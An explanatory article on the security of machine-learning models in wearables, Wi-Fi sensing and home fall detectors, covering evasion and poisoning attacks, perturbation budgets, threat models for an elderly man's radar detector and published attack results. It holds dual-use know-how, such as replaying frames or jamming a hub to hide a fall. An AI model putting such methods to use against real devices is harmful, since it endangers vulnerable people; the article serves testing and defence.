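# Security of machine learning in mobile and home sensing

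## Sensing models in phones, wearables and homes

Phones, watches, Wi-Fi routers and electricity meters produce streams of numbers, such as accelerations along three axes or a household's total consumption in watts. Machine learning models use these data to detect what is happening to people and in buildings, for example that the wearer of a watch has fallen, somebody is walking through the hall or the kettle is on. Computer scientists call the wider field ubiquitous or pervasive computing. The security of its models concerns attackers who change what a sensor measures or what a model learns from, or who use the model or the signal to find out something private.

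### From a fall to an emergency call

Apple Watch uses an accelerometer and a gyroscope to detect hard falls, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to enable and use Apple Watch fall detection*. At rest, the accelerometer reads 1 g because something is holding it up against gravity. The reading drops towards zero while the wearer is falling, then jumps to several g at impact. The gyroscope measures how fast the wrist is turning.

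Such devices usually take tens to hundreds of readings a second, according to *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Software cuts the stream into windows. At 50 readings a second, a two-second window from a three-axis accelerometer holds 300 numbers. In a typical design, the software filters out noise and then either computes features, such as the highest peak or the energy at each frequency, or passes the window to a neural network that learns its own features. The model scores every activity on its list, and the highest-scoring activity becomes the label for that window.

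A label matters because of the action it triggers. After a hard fall, the Apple Watch taps the wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. Apple says the watch waits for a response if the wearer is moving. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it counts down 30 seconds, calls the emergency services and alerts the wearer's emergency contacts. Apple warns that the watch cannot detect all falls and that high-impact activity may set it off. Both errors therefore occur without an attacker. An attacker could also want to cause either one, since a missed fall can leave a person on the floor and a false alarm can send an ambulance to somebody who is well.

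*ActivityNarrated* (2026), a benchmark for wearable sensing, notes that most pipelines in the field assume fixed-length windows, a fixed set of sensors, and a closed list of activities. A model built on these assumptions is more likely to make errors when a stumble spans two windows or the user wears the watch on the other wrist.

### What else the models infer

Activity recognition infers what a person is doing from sensor data, and it can work without a sensor on the body. The American internet provider Comcast (2026) offers an opt-in feature called WiFi Motion, which detects changes in the radio signal between a home's router and a connected device and notifies the customer of unexpected movement. The customer chooses up to three stationary devices, and each forms an oval sensing area with the router. Comcast says the home's layout and building materials can limit detection, and it does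 not guarantee performance.

Radio sensing rests on two measurements. Received signal strength is the power at which a device receives a transmitter, usually in dBm, which means decibels relative to one milliwatt. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, give the formula

RSSI = P_t + G_t + G_r − 10·n·log₁₀(d) + X

where P_t is the transmitted power, G_t and G_r are the antenna gains, d is the distance, n describes how fast the signal weakens in that environment, and X is a random term for obstructions and fading. With n = 3, doubling the distance lowers the reading by about 9 dB. A wall or a passing person can change it by several decibels too, so signal strength alone is a poor ruler.

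Channel state information (CSI) is finer. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies called subcarriers, and every packet carries pilot symbols that the receiver knows in advance. By comparing the arriving pilots with the known ones, the receiver estimates how the channel changed the signal's amplitude and phase on each subcarrier and antenna. The signal travels by several paths at once, some direct and some by reflection, and the estimate is their sum:

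H(f, t) = Σ αᵢ·e^(−j2πfτᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the attenuation of path i and τᵢ is its delay. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so if a person's movement lengthens a reflected path by 3 cm, that path's phase reverses, and a reflection that had strengthened the signal now weakens it. Walking and breathing produce different patterns of these changes over time.

Fingerprint positioning finds a location by matching current radio measurements to measurements recorded at known places. In a hospital, for example, a surveyor records the signal strength of every access point at each spot. A visitor's phone later measures the same access points, and a model returns the closest match. Next-place prediction uses a person's past movements to predict where they will go next, so that a home can start the heating before its occupant arrives. Load disaggregation estimates each appliance's electricity consumption from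 the household's total, without a meter on every plug. A 2,000-watt increase that lasts three minutes looks like a kettle, and a small load that switches on and off all day looks like a refrigerator.

*Securing Pervasive Systems Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Lagesse, Burkard and Perez, cites three pieces of early research: a 2009 study by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues on predicting mobile users' locations, a 2015 comparison of indoor positioning algorithms by Bozkurt and colleagues, and Supero, a home power monitor that Phillips and colleagues presented in 2013.

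### Evasion, poisoning and leakage

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. An evasion attack changes the input to a model in use so that the model's output is wrong. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model later makes errors. In fall detection, evasion would make one real fall look like sitting down, whereas poisoning would teach the model to classify falls of that type as sitting down. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error.

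A model can leak private information even when it makes no errors. An attacker who can query it may work out whether a certain person's records were in its training data, or may train a second model to infer traits such as height or gender from the first model's outputs. The raw signal can also leak private information. Gizmodo reports that researchers in Germany identified people with 99.5% accuracy from beamforming data, the feedback that Wi-Fi devices use to aim their signals. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 200 publications and identifies three roles for wireless signals: the target of an attack, a tool for spying, and a means of protection, for instance by recognising an authorised person's gait.

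In a white-box attack, the attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can train a surrogate model and build an attack against it that may transfer to the original model. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong answer, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker can add to many different inputs instead of computing a new one for each.

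Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error, and it can change a great deal with small differences in definition. Han and colleagues define misclassification as f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), meaning that the model f gives a different output once the attacker adds the change δ to the input x. Under this definition, a change that corrects a mistake counts as a success. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, instead require the output to differ from the true label, so an input the model already gets wrong counts as a success with no attack. This matters in sensing because models can make many errors before any attack. *Robust In-the-Wild Exercise Recognition from a Single Wearable* (2025) describes a competition entry that reached 61.72% accuracy on real exercise data, where people performed the exercises differently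 and wore the sensors inconsistently. For such a model, the second definition would give a success rate of about 38% with no attack, unless the tester first excluded the inputs the model gets wrong.

### How an evasion attack finds its perturbation

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its loss L, a number that is large when the output is far from the right answer y. An evasion attack holds the parameters still and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step:

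x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each number in the input would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every number then moves by the same small amount ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes suffice. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds the results, the attack shifts the total by ε·m·n. With 300 inputs, an average weight of 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the total shifts by 0.3, though no reading changes by more than 0.05. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because its changes don't consistently push the total in one direction. Radio windows give an attacker far more values to change. One sample in NTU-Fi, a laboratory CSI dataset, has 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 values. However, a model with more inputs usually gives each a smaller weight.

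Neural networks are not linear, so one large step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the repeated form, projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The attacker takes a small step α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again. After each step, the projection Π moves the input back to the nearest point within the perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the test allows. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. The evidence comes from experiments on two image datasets and does not cover attackers who exceed the budget.

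The same paper sets out adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ in the allowed set S that harms the model most, and the outer part adjusts the model to perform well despite that change. For images, researchers usually choose S so that a person would not notice the change. People don't inspect CSI or accelerometer data by eye, so anyone testing a sensing model has to justify S from physics or from the attacker's access.

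Adversarial training is a security method, but many papers with "adversarial learning" in the title are about domain adaptation, not attacks. Domain adaptation aims to make a model work on new people, devices or buildings. In the common design, one network extracts features, and a second network, the "adversary", is trained to identify which person or device produced them. The first is trained to make the second fail. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025), a survey about carrying models over to new settings, cites one such paper, "Adversarial multi-view networks for activity recognition". Readers looking for security evidence can check for a stated attacker, a perturbation budget and an attack success rate.

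### Budgets in decibels

Radio engineers measure perturbations by power. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio, the attacker's power divided by the signal's. In decibels it is

PSR = 10·log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²)

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Power goes with the square of amplitude, so a perturbation D decibels below the signal has 10^(−D/20) of its amplitude. At 20 dB that is 10^(−20/20), or 10%. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested four budgets, which convert as follows.

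| Perturbation below the signal | Share of the signal's amplitude | Share of its power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 10% |
| 5 dB | 56% | 32% |

A larger number of decibels below the signal thus means a weaker attacker. The percentages apply to the window as a whole, so at 20 dB an attacker could put all the perturbation's energy into one hundredth of the readings, where it would be as strong as the average signal. The size of the change also depends on where the signal is measured. Many pipelines subtract each subcarrier's mean before the model receives the data. This removes the large steady part of the signal, so 10% of what remains is a much smaller change than 10% of what the antenna received.

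A perturbation stands out more when there is less noise. Sadeghi and Larsson's second measure, the perturbation-to-noise ratio, is the sum of the perturbation-to-signal ratio and the signal-to-noise ratio, all in decibels. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal is 10 dB below the noise on a poor link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. On a clean link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, it is 10 dB above the noise, and a receiver has some chance of detecting it.

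### Fixed test sets and changing settings

Most of these methods were developed on image test sets, where the collection of pictures is fixed, each picture has a trusted label, and the attacker can edit individual pixels. Sensing differs from this setting in ways that sometimes help the attacker and sometimes help the defender.

The defender's largest advantage is that an attack must pass through the physical world. An attacker who transmits a signal cannot control how it arrives, because the radio channel changes its phase and strength. In the simulations of *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), a low-power attack that ignored the channel did little more than no attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes build physical limits into the projection step. Their perturbations must vary smoothly over time, spread across neighbouring subcarriers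 and match the correlation between antennas, as real interference would. These limits only approximate a radio channel, and because the perturbations are applied to stored data and never transmitted, the work does not show that an attack would survive a real one. The defender loses the advantage if malicious software on the device can edit readings after the sensor produces them.

Continuous sensing makes attacks harder when the system waits before it acts. Apple Watch waits for a minute of immobility before it places an automatic call, so one false label is not enough to trigger the call. If an attack succeeded on half of all windows independently, it would succeed on five in a row only 3% of the time. The true figure is higher because a perturbation that works on one window will often work on its neighbours. When a single window can trigger the action, continuous sensing helps the attacker,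 since every window is another attempt. It also makes false alarms a problem for defences that try to detect attacks. With a window every two seconds, a detector that wrongly flags one window in a thousand produces 43 false alarms a day.

Concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between the data and the right answer, hurts the defender more than the attacker. Bian and colleagues trace it even within a single user to fatigue, a shifted sensor or a new context. TechSpot reports that early Wi-Fi sensing often struggled to tell movement from ordinary fluctuations in a home's radio environment. A defence that treats unusual data as hostile will reject harmless changes such as new furniture or a limp, and loosening it to prevent this will let more attacks through. Drift also affects the attacker, because a perturbation tuned to last month's room may no longer work.

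Many systems handle drift by continuing to learn after deployment, which gives attackers an opportunity for poisoning that a fixed model does not. Lagesse and colleagues describe a malicious phone app that skews sensor readings and a smart home that learns to turn the oven on as its owner leaves for work, and they argue that existing defences suit only static settings. A defender who controls the updates can at least repair a model without recalling the device. But labelling sensor data takes manual work, synchronised video or the user's own reports, so the owner of a deployed model seldom has recent, verified examples to check new data against, which makes it hard to know when the model needs repair. An attacker with query access, however, can train a surrogate using the target model's outputs as labels.

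CSI-Bench, another dataset in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's study, contains data from 16 device types in 26 environments. An attack tuned to one smart plug may fail on another, so the variety of devices makes it harder to attack many homes at once. It doesn't protect a particular victim from an attacker who has bought the same model, and manufacturers must repeat every security test on every device type.

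Limited computing power helps the attacker, who can prepare on a large computer while the defence has to run on a watch or a smart plug. The models in the same study have between 0.6 million and 96 million parameters, and at four bytes per parameter the largest needs 384 megabytes. Defences that classify many noisy copies of every input multiply the computation for each window of sensor data. Adversarial training adds computation only before the device ships, so the finished model runs no slower.

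Testing on image datasets also leaves out attacks by the person being sensed, who is assumed to be the victim. A user of a phone, wearable or home sensor may want the model to give a wrong answer. Examples are an employee whose phone reports attendance, a customer whose insurer rewards exercise, and a tenant who does not want the electricity meter to show when the flat is empty. Such users can shake the phone, hand the watch to a friend, move the router or supply false labels without knowing anything about gradients. They have the best access of any attacker, although many people would call the tenant's interference self-defence.

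## Deciding who could attack and what they could change

A threat model is a written statement of who might interfere with a system, what they can access, what they know and what they want. Testers need one before they can set a sensible perturbation budget, because a carer who is alone with a sensor can tamper with it in ways that a stranger in the street cannot.

Suppose a man of 84 lives alone with a radar fall detector on his living-room wall. The radar turns reflections into frames that show the distance and speed of whatever is moving. A small hub runs a model on those frames and calls a monitoring centre when it detects a fall. The manufacturer retrains the model on data from customers' homes and sends out a new version every few months. A paid carer visits on weekdays, and the man's daughter can see an activity log on her phone.

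### Seven points of access

| Point of access | Who can reach it | What they can change | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | The resident, visitors, neighbours within radio range | Movements, furniture, reflecting objects, radio interference | Little money, but they have to be nearby |
| Sensor hardware | Anyone alone in the room, the installer | The sensor's position, power supply and readings | A minute with the device, or equipment that sends it a false signal |
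| Operating system and apps | The manufacturer, an intruder, an app with enough permissions | Readings after they leave the sensor, settings, alerts | A software flaw, or a permission that the user grants |
| Network | Anyone on the home Wi-Fi, the internet provider | Whether data arrive and, without encryption, what they contain | The Wi-Fi password, or a jammer |
| Shared databases | Contributors, the database's operator | Records that many homes rely on, such as the locations of Wi-Fi access points | Enough accounts and devices to outweigh honest records |
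| Training data | Customers, labelling staff, the manufacturer | Examples and their labels | Patience, since nothing happens until the next update |
| Model file | The manufacturer, its cloud host, a buyer who extracts the file from a hub | Every output; a copy also permits white-box attacks | Staff access, or a hub and the skill to open it |

Most attacks in the upper rows require the attacker to be near one home, while those in the lower rows can affect thousands of homes from far away. Turning the radar to face the wall harms one man, but corrupting the training data could harm every customer at the next update.

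*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) considers three points of entry for an attack on a smart-home radar: when the radar generates frames, while the frames travel to a server in the house, and just before the model receives them. An attacker who can edit frames in transit or on the hub would find it easier to replay yesterday's frames of an empty room, or stop the hub from placing the call, than to compute a perturbation.

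An attacker can target sensor hardware without access to the software. *SoK* (2025), which organises research on sensor vulnerabilities, divides these attacks into those that drown out the measurement with noise, those that produce a plausible false reading, and those that pick up private information the sensor leaks. It rates how much the attacker knows about the sensor, not the whole system, so an attack may require knowing the exact sensor model but nothing about the neural network. *Sensor Security* (2022) assumes an attacker who has brief access near the device and sends it sound, light or a magnetic field. Sound, for instance, can disturb a motion sensor. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* reviews such attacks and finds that moving targets are generally hard to aim at. A watch being worn is therefore harder to aim at than a radar on a wall.

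### Who might interfere with the detector

A stranger nearby has the least access. They can transmit radio signals or listen to them through a wall. Han and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses a house's Wi-Fi signals to tell that it is empty. Such a thief has no reason to break the detector, because its signals are useful to the thief.

A malicious app on the daughter's phone cannot reach the radar, but with enough permissions it could read the activity log or hide a notification. Its developer can target many families without knowing where any of them live. A dishonest contributor is another customer, or one person posing as many customers, who sends the manufacturer false data. This attacker also never comes near the man's home, and more likely wants to damage the manufacturer than to hide one man's fall.

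Household members and carers know the routine and have time alone with the equipment. A carer who skips visits would want the activity log to show that they came. Southern Maryland News Net's *California Woman’s Entire 5 Year Sentence Suspended After Committing Medicaid Fraud* (2025) describes a care worker who kept clocking in by phone for her grandmother's care while the grandmother was in hospital or away on holiday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports charges against 18 people for allegedly billing Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, while they were in prison, at work in a stadium or on a cruise. The electronic system for checking home visits accepted a tap in a smartphone app or a phone call. The federal prosecutor David Metcalf pointed out that this does not prove the carer was there. A radar log might prove it, so a dishonest carer has a reason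 to tamper with the radar.

The service provider can change any part of the system without breaking in. Every false alarm takes up staff time, so a less sensitive model saves money, but it also misses more falls. The provider could choose such a model without anyone intending harm.

The man himself may fear that a record of falls will put him in a care home, and he can unplug the hub or cancel the alerts. Other users fake activity or location for money. *NoiSense* (2017), a paper on detecting tampered sensor data in industrial plants, also counts the end users of smart energy monitors as possible attackers.

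### A missed fall, a false alarm and a learned habit

To cause a missed fall, the attacker must be interfering when the man falls. If he falls twice a year, an hour of interference at a random time has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of coinciding with a fall. The attacker therefore has to interfere continuously or disable the detector permanently, and both give the defender more chances to notice.

To cause a false alarm, an attacker has to succeed only once, at a time they choose. The alarm may send an ambulance to the man's house, although a call handler can speak to him first and cancel it. Repeated false alarms could do more damage, because he may switch the detector off, and it will then miss every fall.

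An error the model has learned persists after the interference stops. Suppose the hub treats each cancelled alert as a correction, and the man cancels several after real falls because he got up unaided and dislikes the fuss. The model may learn to classify a slow slide from a chair as sitting down. It may then miss a fall when he cannot get up, and a detector that looks for perturbed inputs would find nothing because the sensor data has not been altered. A carer could cause the same error deliberately by cancelling the alerts. Restoring the factory model would remove the error, but also anything useful the model had learned about how he walks with a stick.

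Ozbulak and colleagues distinguish global responses, which call in a third party such as the police or an ambulance, from local responses, which stay inside the house, such as turning on a light. The distinction is based on who responds, so it is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. A resident can correct a local error, but only when at home. Lagesse and colleagues imagine an oven that learns to come on as its owner leaves for work, a local response with nobody there to correct it. A call to a monitoring centre, a global response, brings in somebody who can question the alarm.

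### When interference protects the person sensed

Suppose the man wants fall detection but doesn't want the manufacturer to know how often he gets up at night. He buys a device that disturbs the radar just enough for the model to mislabel his trips to the bathroom. The manufacturer would call this an evasion attack, while he would call it privacy protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) calls this change of view "Reframing the Adversary as an Ally" in its subtitle.

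Attacks and privacy protection need different measures of success. For example, if a model reports only whether a home is occupied, a perturbation that reverses every answer has an attack success rate of 100%, but an observer who notices the reversal can undo it and recover the original answers. If the home is empty half the time, the best privacy protection leaves the observer no better off than guessing, so a success rate of 50% would be ideal for the resident but mediocre for an attacker.

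Privacy protection also has to work all day. At one window every two seconds, there are 43,200 a day, so a device that hides the man's activity in 99% of them still exposes it in 432, which may be enough to show when he went to bed. He needs the detector to keep recognising falls, too. A privacy test should therefore measure what an observer can still infer and how many more falls the detector misses because of the protection.

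### How much the attacker knows

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much an attack depends on knowledge of the model. They used 2,347 radar recordings of nine people making six hand gestures, so their results do not directly cover falls. They edited stored frames and counted an attack as successful if the model predicted a specific wrong gesture chosen in advance. They allowed one second to compute each perturbation, assuming that frames reach the model without delay. On one graphics processor, that was enough time for about 200 steps of an iterative gradient attack against their smaller model.

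A second attack avoided the time limit because an attacker could prepare it in advance and reuse it. The models expected 50 frames, so the researchers padded shorter gesture recordings with a neutral frame. The attack changed only this padding.

| What the attacker has | Success of the gradient attacks | Success of the padding attack |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 97–100% | 74–84% |
| The same architecture and similar data | 31–79% | 51–68% |
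| The training data, but a different architecture | 27–35% | 28–48% |
| Similar data and a different architecture | 18–30% | 25–41% |

The ranges cover two network designs and, in the middle column, two attack methods. When the attacker knew less, the padding attack usually did better, though it used stronger perturbations. A detector that analyses a continuous stream may have no padding to attack, but testers should look for similar weaknesses in any data its software adds or discards.

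Even the lowest success rates could matter. If an 18% rate held for falls, an attacker would probably fail to hide one particular fall, but five independent attempts to cause a false alarm would succeed at least once 63% of the time. An attacker who buys the same detector and extracts its model moves from the bottom row of the table to the top.

### What people have actually done

Documented cheating has been much simpler. Fortune (2016) quotes a man whose wife attached her Fitbit to the dog during a step-counting contest, and the dog logged 3,000 steps. Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes devices costing $3 to $9 that swing a phone to produce 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. One seller made over 25,000 sales in 30 days. Some buyers wanted to promote a celebrity, some had to meet a university's target of 10,000 steps a day, and others wanted rewards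 from payment and insurance apps. Checking the sensor data for edits would not catch these devices, because the phone really is moving.

People usually fake a location by changing the data in software. The Star's *Fake work attendance app for Alibaba’s office tool DingTalk lands developer* (2021) reports that a Beijing court jailed the head of an app company for five and a half years because its products had let tens of thousands of people fake their attendance at work. Feng reports in the South China Morning Post that DingTalk required employees to clock in within a set area, and that the app company's products faked location, Wi-Fi and photo data. Checking the location against nearby Wi-Fi would not have helped much, since the same apps could fake both.

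The artist Simon Weckert attacked shared data by pulling a cart of 99 phones through Berlin until Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. Android Authority reports that the cart had to keep moving, and that a single vehicle passing at normal speed made Maps show normal traffic again. Others later created a false jam with as few as 20 phones. The trick worked on empty streets because there was no genuine data to offset the false data. Training data for fall detectors may have a similar weakness because real falls are rare, so a dishonest contributor has few genuine examples to outweigh.

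No known incident involved a gradient-based attack on a deployed sensing model. Evidence from other fields is similar. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposed real-world cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and found that many did not involve a malicious attack outside academia. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends testing simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

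The absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence for sensing than it may seem. A fall detector misses some falls even without an attack, so a family would have little reason to suspect one, and an investigator could not find one without the original frames. Still, a manufacturer with a limited testing budget should first test what happens when an attacker unplugs the hub, replays frames or cancels alerts.

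### How hard physical sensor attacks are

Attacks that send false signals to a sensor take more skill than attaching a tracker to a dog. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 of them on drones and other robotic vehicles. The 12 were six types of attack, each in the version that earlier researchers had demonstrated and in a worst case where the attacker overcomes the practical obstacles, for example by disturbing every motion sensor at once.

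Six of the 12 published attacks failed at first. One sent false GPS signals to a vehicle, but the vehicle's receiver also used other satellite systems, and its software compared the result with data from the motion sensors. The attack worked only after the team installed a GPS-only receiver and changed the software to give GPS more weight. The team then built a tool that runs the same simulated journey with and without an attack while varying conditions such as the sensors, software version and surroundings. An attack needed 4.4 types of condition on average, and the original papers had not reported many of them. Once the team met those conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked.

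Kim and colleagues next checked 30,059 logs from real vehicles and found that, on average, 57.08% of the configurations were vulnerable. An attacker who knew the target's configuration succeeded 2.9 times as often as one who did not. Vulnerability varied widely. In the 101 logs from vehicles running the ArduPilot software, the demonstrated sound attack could not crash the vehicle in any case, while the worst-case version could crash it in 64%. The software version also mattered. The same magnetic interference crashed a drone running an old version of ArduPilot, made one running a later version lose height, and had no visible effect on one running a still newer version.

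These percentages don't apply to a radar on a living-room wall, but a manufacturer can use the same method. Suppose an attack on the fall detector works only if the radar runs old software, as it does in 30% of homes, and faces a window, as it does in 20%. If the two conditions are independent, 6% of homes are exposed. The manufacturer would have to recalculate this figure after each software update. A carer who can see both the software version and the window already knows whether the attack would work in that home.

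The study also traced many of the crashes to the vehicles' own fail-safe software, which was meant to handle sensor disturbances. If the hub responds to heavy interference by pausing detection without alerting anyone, an attacker with a jammer can make it miss a fall without fooling the model.

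## Testing activity recognition from body-worn sensors

Researchers usually test activity classifiers by editing stored accelerometer and gyroscope recordings. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show what an attacker who controlled the readings could do. Tests on a real device are still needed to show whether anyone could gain that control.

### How far a small change moves the score

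A window of 128 readings on three axes holds 384 numbers. Suppose a linear model labels the window as walking if the weighted total of these numbers is above zero. The weights average 0.1 per g in size, ignoring their signs. An attacker who changes every reading by 0.02 g, each in the direction that lowers the total, moves the score by

384 × 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77

A walking window with a score of 0.5 would then get the wrong label. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.04.

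The attack gets weaker if the device smooths its readings or the attacker controls only some of the sensors. The table assumes weights of +0.1 and −0.1 in random order, and a filter that replaces every four consecutive readings with their average.

| Restriction on the attacker | Score shift from 0.02 g | Change per reading needed to shift the score by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.013 g |
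| Smoothing | 0.29 | 0.035 g |
| Control of one axis | 0.26 | 0.039 g |
| Smoothing and control of one axis | 0.10 | 0.104 g |

Smoothing would not weaken the attack if the four weights in each group had the same sign, as they might in a model that responds to slow movements. A tester therefore cannot assume that the filter helps, and has to attack the whole pipeline, including the filter.

In *Adar* (2019), Sah and Ghasemzadeh used simple evasion attacks to cut one neural network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and a convolutional network's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Adversarial training raised the first network's robustness by 49.1% in the worst case, but its accuracy on unaltered data fell by 13.2%, a loss users would notice every day even if nobody attacked them.

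### Transfer between models, wearers and positions

An attacker who cannot inspect a watch's model may train a surrogate on public data and use it to design an attack. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, measured how well this works with three sets of accelerometer recordings. UCI covers 30 people with a phone at the waist, MHEALTH covers ten people with devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, and Daily Log covers seven people during their ordinary routines. The researchers cut all three into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, and scaled the values to between −1 and 1. They then altered windows to fool one model and gave the same windows to another.

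| What differs between the two models | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model, UCI and MHEALTH | 80–90% | 5–72% |
| Type of model, Daily Log | 52–80% | 0.1–6% |
| Wearers | High, but lower on Daily Log | Unsuccessful |
| Position, from wrist to chest | Over 90% at best | Up to 80% |
| Position, from chest to ankle | 0–40% | Almost 0% |
| Position, from ankle to wrist | Up to 98% | 0% |
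| Dataset, from UCI to MHEALTH | 0–40% | 0% |
| Dataset, from Daily Log to UCI | 5–83% | Up to 11.5% |

The first two rows give results for one iterative gradient attack on five other types of model. The lower rows cover several attack methods, and most cover several perturbation budgets.

Attackers found it much easier to cause some error than a particular one. The success rate of targeted attacks often matters more for safety, since some errors, such as mistaking jogging for running, do little harm. A tester should choose target labels by their consequences. Sah and Ghasemzadeh mostly used "sitting" as the target label.

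Differences between people blocked targeted attacks, but they also caused ordinary errors. One MHEALTH model labelled 99.66% of windows correctly for the five people in its own dataset, but only 66.55% for the other five. Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that attacks transfer between two models because of what both have learned. Transfer and accuracy on new people were both lowest on Daily Log. If they are right, a manufacturer that makes its model work better for new wearers may also make it easier to attack with a surrogate. The manufacturer would then have to repeat the transfer test after each improvement.

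Sah and Ghasemzadeh's success rates for untargeted attacks do not fit their stated definition, which is the share of altered windows that the second model labels wrongly. One attack on UCI scored 7.57% against a model that got about 24% of windows wrong without any attack. Presumably they left out the windows the model already got wrong, or counted changes in its output instead of errors. The difference is largest for body positions, where the second model was right on only 19–24% of the first position's windows before the attack, so leaving the windows unaltered would score at least 76% under the stated definition.

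The position test also differs from a real attack. The researchers gave a chest model altered wrist recordings, but an attacker would have to alter the chest sensor's recordings. A more realistic test would compute a perturbation with the wrist model and add it to chest data.

The perturbation budgets were also large, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 in the tests across people, positions and datasets. If the original recordings ran from −2 g to 2 g, these budgets would equal 0.2 g to 1.8 g, or 10 to 90 times the change in the linear example. The tests between model types altered 45 summary features instead of raw readings, so an attacker would still have to find movements or readings that produce those features.

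The result also depended on the attack. The Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model, succeeded almost every time against the model it was computed on, but only 3–51% of the time against the other types. A change just large enough to fool one model is often too small to fool another. Someone who tested only this method would conclude that the watch was weak against insiders and fairly safe from everyone else. However, the iterative attack succeeded against the same models at least half the time.

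### Controlling one device out of three

Activity recognition can combine data from devices on several parts of the body, and an attacker may control just one of them. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) assumed that the attacker had taken over the ankle device in the MHEALTH dataset. This device supplies nine of the 23 channels, three each from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. The attacker could read and change those nine but could not see what the chest and wrist devices were recording at the time.

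The attacker knew the target model and used it to train a generator network that turned ankle readings into perturbations. Training the generator also required chest and wrist data. In the easiest case for the attacker, the researchers supplied the real values. In the other cases, an estimator trained on data from either five or three other people predicted them from the ankle readings. The researchers trained the target model on data from eight people and tested the attack on data from the remaining two.

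The attack success ratio was the share of attacked time slots in which the model gave the attacker's chosen label. With real training values, every attempt to turn raised arms into bending knees succeeded. Turning jogging into running was among the hardest, but even the least successful pair of activities exceeded 50%. With the three-person estimator, turning raised arms into walking still usually worked, but turning them into jogging or jumping mostly failed. An average over all pairs would hide this difference, so a tester should report each pair separately. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes how a poisoning attacker may prefer to flip labels between similar activities, so the activities easiest to confuse by evasion may not be the easiest to confuse by poisoning.

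The ankle device may also have been the best one for an attacker to control. A separate model that used only ankle data recognised at least 88% of the examples of every activity, whereas a wrist-only model recognised 53% of walking examples. The experiment shows that adding devices is not a defence by itself, but not that an attacker with the wrist or chest device would do as well. The generated signals differed greatly from real movement, so checks that compare data between sensors might detect them.

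Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, restricted the attacker further, to changing one group of channels at a time, such as the ankle accelerometer. They combined two existing gradient-based attacks and tried eight sensor groups with 12 target activities each. The targeted success rate was 96.46%, and perturbations made for one sensor worked on another 28–42% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about which sensors are most vulnerable, so its rankings are not a reliable guide for manufacturers deciding which sensor to protect. Its abstract gives accelerometers the highest vulnerability, at 99.83%, while its list of contributions ranks heart sensors and single-axis sensors as more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors.

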